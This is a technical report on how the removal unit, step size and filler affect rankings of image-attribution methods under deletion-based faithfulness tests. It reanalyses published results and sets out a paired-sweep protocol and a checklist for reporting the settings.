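On CIFAR10, τ between Pixel Flipping and Selectivity was 0.79. Of the 66 pairs that twelve maps make, the two tests ordered 59 the same way and seven the opposite way, a noticeable change given that the unit grew only from one pixel to four.

The agreement was weaker on ImageNet, where the unit grew from one pixel to 196, and the correlation wasn't statistically significant for at least one of the two networks. With 12 maps and the paper's correction for multiple comparisons, τ has to reach roughly 0.6 to be significant, which suggests that about a dozen or more pairs of maps changed order on that network.

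Stassin and colleagues suspect that the type of map affects the results. They warn that gradient methods, whose highest-scored pixels are scattered across the image, will usually beat other methods in these tests. This fits the earlier evidence about scattered holes. They advise using the tests only to compare methods with similar maps, such as two gradient methods.

The unit also affected how much the choice of filler mattered. The researchers repeated the ImageNet tests on ResNet-50 with black, white and two kinds of random values as fillers. For Selectivity, τ stayed above 0.85 between any two fillers, so at most four of the 66 pairs changed order. For Pixel Flipping, τ sometimes fell below 0.2, so at least 27 pairs changed order in those cases. Replacing scattered single pixels creates far more new edges than replacing tiles, so the contrast between the filler and the surrounding pixels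 can influence the model more.

This makes patches the safer choice when the best filler is unknown. The stable ranking still contained an obvious error, since both Selectivity and Pixel Flipping gave the random map a good rank on ResNet-50. No faithfulness metric in the study consistently put all three dummy maps at the bottom.

### Searching for settings that favour one method

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, set out to produce reversals deliberately. They compared LRP, gradient saliency and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model, and searched for settings that would favour whichever method they had chosen. They allowed only settings that other researchers commonly use:

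| Setting | Options |
| --- | --- |
| pixels per step, 28×28 images | 14, 28 or 56 |
| pixels per step, ImageNet | 112, 224 or 448 |
| replacement method | normal noise, uniform noise or blur |
| normalise the attribution scores | yes or no |

The paper calls the number of pixels removed per step the "partition size". In this report it counts as a step size, because the test ranks individual pixels and removes them in batches.

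The researchers used 1,000 small images each from MNIST and FashionMNIST (items of clothing), 500 small chest X-rays from PneumoniaMNIST and 100 ImageNet photographs. They started with 28 pixels per step (224 for ImageNet), uniform noise and no normalisation.

PneumoniaMNIST gave the most striking result, because each of the three methods could be made the winner. A lower score is better:

| PneumoniaMNIST setting | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
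| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| starting setting | **21.31** | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| chosen to favour LRP | **43.53** | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| chosen to favour saliency | 25.86 | **19.61** | 19.99 |
| chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | **19.55** |

Across the four data sets, Wickstrøm and colleagues tried eight times to replace the method that originally ranked first. They succeeded twice on PneumoniaMNIST and once on MNIST, where LRP overtook saliency. On FashionMNIST and ImageNet, saliency stayed first in every setting they report from these attempts.

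Step size, replacement method and normalisation could all change at once, so these results don't directly show which one caused a reversal. However, the scores suggest that the area grows with the number of measurements. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so 28 pixels per step gives 28 measurements. If the outputs are probabilities, each measurement adds at most 1 and the area can't exceed 28, yet some of the MNIST scores after the search are around 50.

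The ratios between the scores support this. If the trapezoidal rule gives every interval a width of 1, $n$ measurements cover a width of $n-1$. Going from 28 to 56 measurements should then multiply every area by 55/27, or 2.04, and going from 28 to 14 should multiply it by 13/27, or 0.48. The three scores are 2.04 to 2.06 times their starting values in the MNIST setting chosen to favour saliency, and 0.48 times their starting values in the one chosen to favour KernelSHAP.

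Dividing each score by the total width gives the average output, which can be compared across step sizes:

| MNIST setting | Probable measurements | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| starting setting | 28 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| blur instead of noise | 28 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| chosen to favour LRP | 56 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| chosen to favour saliency | 56 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
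| chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 14 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

The first row and the last two are practically the same result on different scales. The search halved or doubled the scores without changing how the methods compared.

LRP's rise from last place to first is a real reversal, but it came mainly from the replacement method, not the step size. In the separate comparison shown in the second row, Wickstrøm and colleagues changed only the replacement method, from uniform noise to blur, and LRP moved to first. LRP's average output was 0.18 higher than saliency's in the starting setting, 0.14 lower with blur, and 0.15 lower in the setting chosen to favour LRP. The blur therefore accounts for about 95% of the swing, and the finer step and any change in normalisation account for the remaining 5% at most.

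The scale also inflates the improvements the paper reports for individual methods. In another experiment, Wickstrøm and colleagues searched for the setting that gave each method its lowest score. Because the area grows with the number of measurements, this search favours the largest step, which takes the fewest measurements, whatever the quality of the map. The next table shows how much of saliency's improvement remains after rescaling, assuming the search chose the largest step.

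| Data set | Reported score | Reported reduction | Average output | Reduction after rescaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 20.23 → 6.80 | 66% | 0.75 → 0.52 | 30% |
| FashionMNIST | 15.65 → 4.72 | 70% | 0.58 → 0.36 | 37% |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 23.28 → 4.23 | 82% | 0.86 → 0.33 | 62% |
| ImageNet | 124.93 → 37.53 | 70% | 0.56 → 0.34 | 40% |

The remaining reductions are still large, so the tests are sensitive to their settings. But on every data set, halving the number of measurements would by itself have cut the reported score by about half.

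The PneumoniaMNIST reversals also look different after rescaling. The setting chosen to favour LRP roughly doubles all three starting scores, and LRP was already first. For each method, the other two settings give scores within about 2% of each other. Saliency leads by 0.38 in one and KernelSHAP leads by 0.40 in the other, which is at most 0.015 in average output. With 500 images and a standard deviation of 0.2 between images, the standard error is 0.009, so the order of saliency and KernelSHAP may be due to chance.

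The two settings may be the same test run twice. Normalisation that only shifts or rescales the scores keeps the pixels in the same order, so it can't change a deletion curve. Two settings that differ only in normalisation would still give slightly different results because of the random noise in the filler.

On PneumoniaMNIST, LRP falls from first place to last and trails the other two methods by about six points, which is too large a gap to be chance. If the outputs are probabilities, the largest step cannot have produced scores near 20, because it gives only 14 measurements. With the starting filler, LRP comes first at both of the smaller steps, so the replacement method is again the most likely cause, though it could have acted in combination with the step size.

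On MNIST, the three settings with practically the same result differed, in effect, only in step size. Going from 14 to 28 to 56 pixels per step changed each method's average output by less than 0.01, while the closest two methods were more than 0.03 apart. The ranking of methods was the same at all three step sizes.

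## Testing whether a ranking survives and reporting the settings

An evaluator can test whether a ranking depends on granularity by repeating the comparison with several removal units and step sizes. The evaluator should choose them before seeing any scores, because Wickstrøm and colleagues could change which method ranked first just by searching among commonly used settings.

### A sweep over units and step sizes

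1. Write down a small grid, such as single pixels, one patch size and one segmentation. Keep the model, images and filler the same throughout. Where possible, match the amount removed per step, for example 256 pixels and one 16×16 patch.
2. Run every method and several random orders on the same images at every granularity. Halve the step once to check that sampling error doesn't decide the ranking.
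3. For each pair of methods, subtract one score from the other on every image. Compute the average difference and its 95% confidence interval.
4. Call a change of order a reversal only if both intervals exclude zero, on opposite sides. If an interval includes zero, the order is undecided. If it also lies entirely within a margin fixed in advance, such as ±0.025, call the pair a practical tie.
5. Compare the rankings with Kendall's τ, and list the pairs that changed order.

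*MambaLIFT* (2026), which tests an attribution method of the same name for the VMamba image models, is an example of fixing the test in advance. The researchers chose the method's settings on calibration images and named mean-colour replacement as the main test before scoring 1,000 new images. They then repeated the test with a blur. The method remained competitive with the rival method MambaLRP, but its lead didn't carry over to both versions of VMamba. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that deletion and insertion rankings are highly sensitive to the filler in general, so a second filler is useful if there is enough computing time. The evaluator should rerun the whole grid with it rather than change the filler and the unit together.

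Subtracting scores image by image narrows the intervals because some images are easy for every method. Suppose each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 across 1,000 images, and the scores of two methods have a correlation of 0.7. The interval for the difference is then ±0.012 with pairing and ±0.022 without it.

The size of a lead alone doesn't show whether it is reliable. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, a new explainer called Ra-NEM led RISE by 0.039 on the classifier ResNet50 and another method by 0.028 on ConvNeXt. In paired tests on 1,000 images, only the smaller lead met the paper's threshold of p < 0.001.

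Testing more pairs at more granularities also produces more false alarms. With nine independent comparisons at the 95% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 37%. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), which explains classifiers of extremely large images, uses the Holm correction to limit this risk. With nine comparisons, Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/9, the next smallest with 0.05/8 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

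The sample size is the number of images, not the number of settings. *READ* (2026), a paper on attribution for video models, averages ranks over 54 settings but warns that these are not independent, because settings on the same data set share clips. Adding ten more step sizes would make such an average look more certain without adding new images.

### Three methods at three granularities

Suppose an evaluator runs methods X, Y and Z on 1,000 images and obtains these deletion areas, where lower is better:

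| Removal unit | Random order | X | Y | Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| single pixels, 256 per step | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 16×16 patches, one per step | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 49 superpixels, one per step | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Every method does better than random order at every granularity. The full sweep takes 441 runs per image for each order, or about 1.8 million runs for the three methods and one random order. A computer that processes 1,000 images per second can finish it in half an hour.

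The next table gives the paired differences, each with an interval of ±0.012:

| Removal unit | X minus Y | X minus Z | Y minus Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| single pixels | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| 16×16 patches | +0.05 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| 49 superpixels | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.05 |

X is clearly better than Y with pixels, but Y is clearly better with patches and superpixels, so their ranking reverses. Y beats Z with all three units. X beats Z with pixels and is practically tied with it on patches and superpixels, though their printed order differs between those two. The Holm correction doesn't change any of these conclusions.

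Kendall's τ does not distinguish the reversal from the tie. It is 0.33 both between pixels and patches, where X and Y really reverse, and between patches and superpixels, where only the tied pair changes order. If the evaluator leaves out the tied pair, τ is 0 in the first comparison and 1 in the second. With only three methods, a list of the pairs is more informative than any coefficient.

A single summary becomes more useful when there are many methods and granularities. Walther and colleagues used Kendall's W for their superpixel rankings, which measures agreement among several rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. In the example above, W is 0.44.

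The evaluator should report that X ranks best when the test removes pixels and Y when it removes patches or superpixels. Averaging the raw areas would make little sense because the random baseline alone rises from 0.25 to 0.58.

### How far the symmetric score helps

The symmetric relevance gain, the LeRF area minus the MoRF area, is the best-tested way to make rankings less dependent on the settings. In the 40-setting experiment by Blücher and colleagues, it cut the number of different rankings to seven. The variance of LRP's score was 0.0110 for its MoRF gain over random order, 0.0128 for its LeRF gain and 0.0005 for their sum, which equals the symmetric relevance gain.

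The variance falls because the random baseline cancels out of the sum: a change in the baseline raises one gain and lowers the other by the same amount. The reported variances show how closely LRP's gains followed this pattern:

$$0.0005 = 0.0110 + 0.0128 + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}, \qquad \mathrm{Cov} \approx -0.0117.$$

This covariance corresponds to a correlation of −0.98, so nearly all the variation in one gain cancelled variation in the other.

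Cancelling the baseline doesn't explain why there were fewer rankings, because the baseline is the same for every method within one setting and subtracting it can't change their order. A more likely reason is that a high baseline leaves more room for MoRF gains, which then usually dominate the sum, while a low baseline does the same for LeRF gains. The combined score then depends mostly on whichever removal order separates the methods better. If one method is better at MoRF and another at LeRF, the winner can still change with the baseline.

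The remaining swaps were minor, but the experiment covered only gradient methods, LRP and random order. Without Grad-CAM or occlusion, it didn't compare sharp maps with smooth ones, where the choice of unit probably matters most. The reversal between 8×8 and 14×14 tiles that Schulz and colleagues reported also occurred on the symmetric score. The sweep is therefore still necessary, though the symmetric score is a good choice for each of its cells.

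### Averaging ranks over settings

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose a different remedy, the Mean Resilience Rank. It ranks $M$ methods in every setting $a$ of a set $A$, from 0 for the lowest score to $M-1$ for the highest, and averages:

$$\mathrm{MRR}(m) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\frac{\mathrm{rank}_a(m)}{M}.$$

A lower deletion area is better. Choosing a method this way is meant to require good results in many settings, so that nobody can promote a method by picking a single favourable one. Averaged over the paper's four data sets, LRP scored 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and saliency 0.41. The gap between LRP and KernelSHAP is only 0.06 of a place in a three-way ranking.

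Some of the published values look wrong. With three methods and no ties, the averages for a data set must add up to 1, but those for PneumoniaMNIST add up to 0.91. LRP's average on ImageNet is 0.26 with a standard deviation of 0, but a method that always has the same rank can average only 0, 0.33 or 0.67.

The ImageNet result for saliency is also surprising. Saliency scored best in every setting that the paper reports individually, but had the worst average rank. Both can be true only if it came last in at least seven of the other settings, and the paper reports no such setting from its searches for ones that favour saliency's rivals. The averages should be rerun before anyone uses them to choose a method.

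The paper's grid has 18 settings. Testing them all on ImageNet takes 4,704 model runs per image and method, or about nine hours for seven methods and 1,000 images at 1,000 runs per second. If the replacement values are fixed and the normalisation keeps the pixels in the same order, the finest curves alone would give the same information in 1,344 runs.

These redundant settings can also distort the average, because each one is given full weight. In the example with X, Y and Z, Y has the best Mean Resilience Rank, at 0.11 compared with 0.33 for X. If the evaluator instead uses one patch size and three step sizes for single pixels, all three giving the same ranking, X has the best score, at 0.08 compared with 0.25 for Y.

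The ranking also depends on which other methods are compared. Suppose someone adds three weaker variants of X that fall between X and Y on pixels and behind all three original methods elsewhere. In the original grid, X now scores 0.17 and Y scores 0.22, although neither method's results have changed. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that the ranks depend on the competitors and that a badly chosen grid could make manipulation easier. They recommend showing the ranking for each data set alongside the overall average, and reports should do the same for each granularity.

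### Meta-Rank covers models and data sets, but not units

Duan, Li and colleagues, in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024), combine rankings from 26 test cases into a score called Meta-Rank. Each case is a combination of a data set, a convolutional network and a removal order. If method $p$ ranks above method $q$ in a share $P_{pq}$ of the cases, the scores $\kappa$ should satisfy

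$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \log\frac{P_{pq}}{1 - P_{pq}}$$

for every pair. Eight methods give 28 equations for eight unknowns, so usually no set of scores satisfies all of them exactly and the best one can do is a close fit. The odds are infinite if one method wins every case, so software has to cap or smooth them.

The gradient multiplied by the input came first with 2.32, ahead of Integrated Gradients with 2.07. With natural logarithms, that gap corresponds to the first method winning about 56% of cases, close to a tie.

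Results from Duan and colleagues show why it is useful to test a ranking across a wide range of cases. They called two rankings strongly correlated if their rank correlation exceeded 0.8. Only 2 of 18 comparisons between models and 5 of 18 between data sets met this standard, and none of the nine comparisons between MoRF and LeRF did.

However, Meta-Rank removes individual pixels in every test case, so it doesn't test whether its ranking would hold for patches or superpixels. Other results give reasons to doubt that it would. The gradient multiplied by the input scored 0.05 in the 25-superpixel benchmark by Blücher and colleagues, well below plain saliency at 0.25. Taking absolute values before averaging raised its score to 0.19, so cancellation within segments partly explains the low score. Guided Grad-CAM came seventh of eight in Meta-Rank but did very well in the tile tests by Schulz and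 colleagues. These studies also used different models and fillers, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the removal unit. Adding the unit to Meta-Rank as a fourth component of each test case would isolate that effect.

Another weakness of both Meta-Rank and the Mean Resilience Rank is that they count a win by 0.001 as much as a win by 0.10. Treating practical ties as half a win for each method would reduce this problem.

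### Choosing settings to fit the use

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (by Shanklin, Němeček and Biega) gives a reason not to average over all settings. An attribution map can mean that the prediction depends on the highlighted parts, that those parts are enough to support it, or that the scores predict the effect of each change. The paper argues that the purpose of the explanation must determine which meaning applies, and should then justify the choices in the test. On this view, averaging results for pixels and whole objects mixes the answers to two different questions.

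The paper's example is the notice a US lender must send after refusing credit, which has to state the principal reasons. A procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo groups related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise as reasons, such as credit history, so the purpose of the notice in effect determines the unit. That purpose also supports comparing the applicant with someone close to the approval threshold, since the notice should show where the application fell short.

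The same approach can guide image tests. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* considers images in which the relevant evidence may cover less than 0.01% of the area. In a billion-pixel microscope slide, 0.01% is 100,000 pixels, or about two 224×224 tiles. A first step of 1% would remove roughly 200 tiles, so a map that ranks the two decisive tiles first would get the same first measurement as one that ranks them around 150th. The paper therefore spaces the deletion steps logarithmically, with many measurements near the start. Small tiles and small early steps are the right choice for finding a small group of abnormal cells, even if larger units give more stable rankings.

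Removing whole objects or a few large superpixels suits a developer who suspects that a classifier recognises sheep by the grass around them, because the developer needs to know whether the model relies on the animal or the background. A saliency method shouldn't rank lower in this test just because it misplaces the most important pixel within the fleece.

Several settings may be reasonable even when the purpose is known. The sheep test could use SLIC or SAM, 25 or 50 segments, and a plain colour or inpainting. The credit example has a similar problem. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has an effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either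 the short history or the high credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting late payments or inquiries would. The paper concludes that, given the purpose of the notice, there are reasons for both ways of choosing factors, and that the purpose doesn't settle which to use.

The best approach is to choose a grid that suits the evaluation's purpose, then sweep over the settings that the purpose doesn't determine. For the slides, the grid might contain several tile sizes and no large segments. For the sheep, it might contain two segmentation algorithms and two numbers of segments. An average over such a grid is easier to defend because all its settings address the same question. If the ranking still reverses within the grid, the evaluator should report the reversal rather than name a winner.

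### Explainers trained or tuned on the test

Some explainers optimise deletion or insertion scores directly, so they do well on the same test partly because they were trained for it. Ra-NEM trains a network to produce maps with large insertion areas. For each training image, it draws six random numbers of pixels to keep, one from each sixth of the range, so that the network can't adapt to one fixed set of removal levels. It alternates between zeros, noise and blur to fill in the removed pixels.

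In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Ra-NEM beat RISE and Integrated Gradients on ConvNeXt with all three fillers. But its training used the same fillers, and both training and testing used single pixels, so the experiment doesn't show whether Ra-NEM would still lead with patches or superpixels.

Retraining an explainer can also change its score. Five further versions of Ra-NEM for ResNet50 scored 0.581 to 0.602, all below the 0.607 in the main results. Using their average of 0.591 reduces the lead over RISE from 0.039 to 0.023. A confidence interval over images doesn't include this variation, so evaluating a trained explainer requires several training runs.

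*DeepFaith* (2025) uses ten faithfulness metrics to filter the explanations it learns from, so those metrics can't serve as independent tests of the result. *Learn to Rank* trains on deletion and insertion and reports averages over black, mean-colour and blurred fillers, but averaging can hide a poor result with one filler.

Researchers can hold out granularities just as they hold out test images. An explainer trained on single pixels should also be tested on patches and superpixels, and one tuned on 8×8 tiles should be tested on another tile size and an irregular segmentation. An explainer's lead may shrink at the new granularity even without overfitting, because pooling removes fine detail from any map. Comparing it with an untuned method of similar resolution helps distinguish the two causes. If both methods' scores drop by about the same amount, pooling is the likely cause. If only the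 tuned explainer's score drops, its earlier lead probably depended on the test it was tuned for.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies that includes feature granularity and grouping, random seeds, uncertainty and at least one faithfulness metric. Their example of a complete report for Integrated Gradients gives an insertion AUC of 0.74 but omits the removal unit, step size and filler. Without these settings, another researcher couldn't reproduce the number, so deletion and insertion scores need their own checklist.

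Many of the settings can be reported in a few sentences. Pihlgren and Främling, for example, state that they measured at ten equally spaced levels from 0% to 100% removed, used the image's mean colour as filler and removed tied pixels in an arbitrary but fixed order. The table lists all the settings, using a hypothetical test as the example. The grid, the number of images and the paired intervals should be reported with them.

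| Item | What to state | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| removal unit | type, size and alignment with the model's patches | superpixels, the same for every method |
| segmentation settings | algorithm, parameters, requested and actual numbers | SLIC, compactness 10, 49 requested, 41 to 53 returned |
| scoring rule | colour channels, signs, pooling and ties | signed scores, summed over channels, averaged per segment, ties in a fixed random order |
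| step size | units per step, or the exact levels | one segment |
| stopping point | share removed at the last measurement | 100% |
| axes | what each axis measures, and any rescaling | share of pixels removed; probability of the original class, not rescaled |
| integration rule | formula and end points | trapezoidal, weighted by interval width, both ends included |
| replacement method | filler, parameters and random seed | mean colour of the training images |
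| random baseline | number of orders, and score at the same granularity | 10 orders per image, average area 0.58 |
| software version | versions of the evaluation, segmentation and model libraries | version file published with the code |
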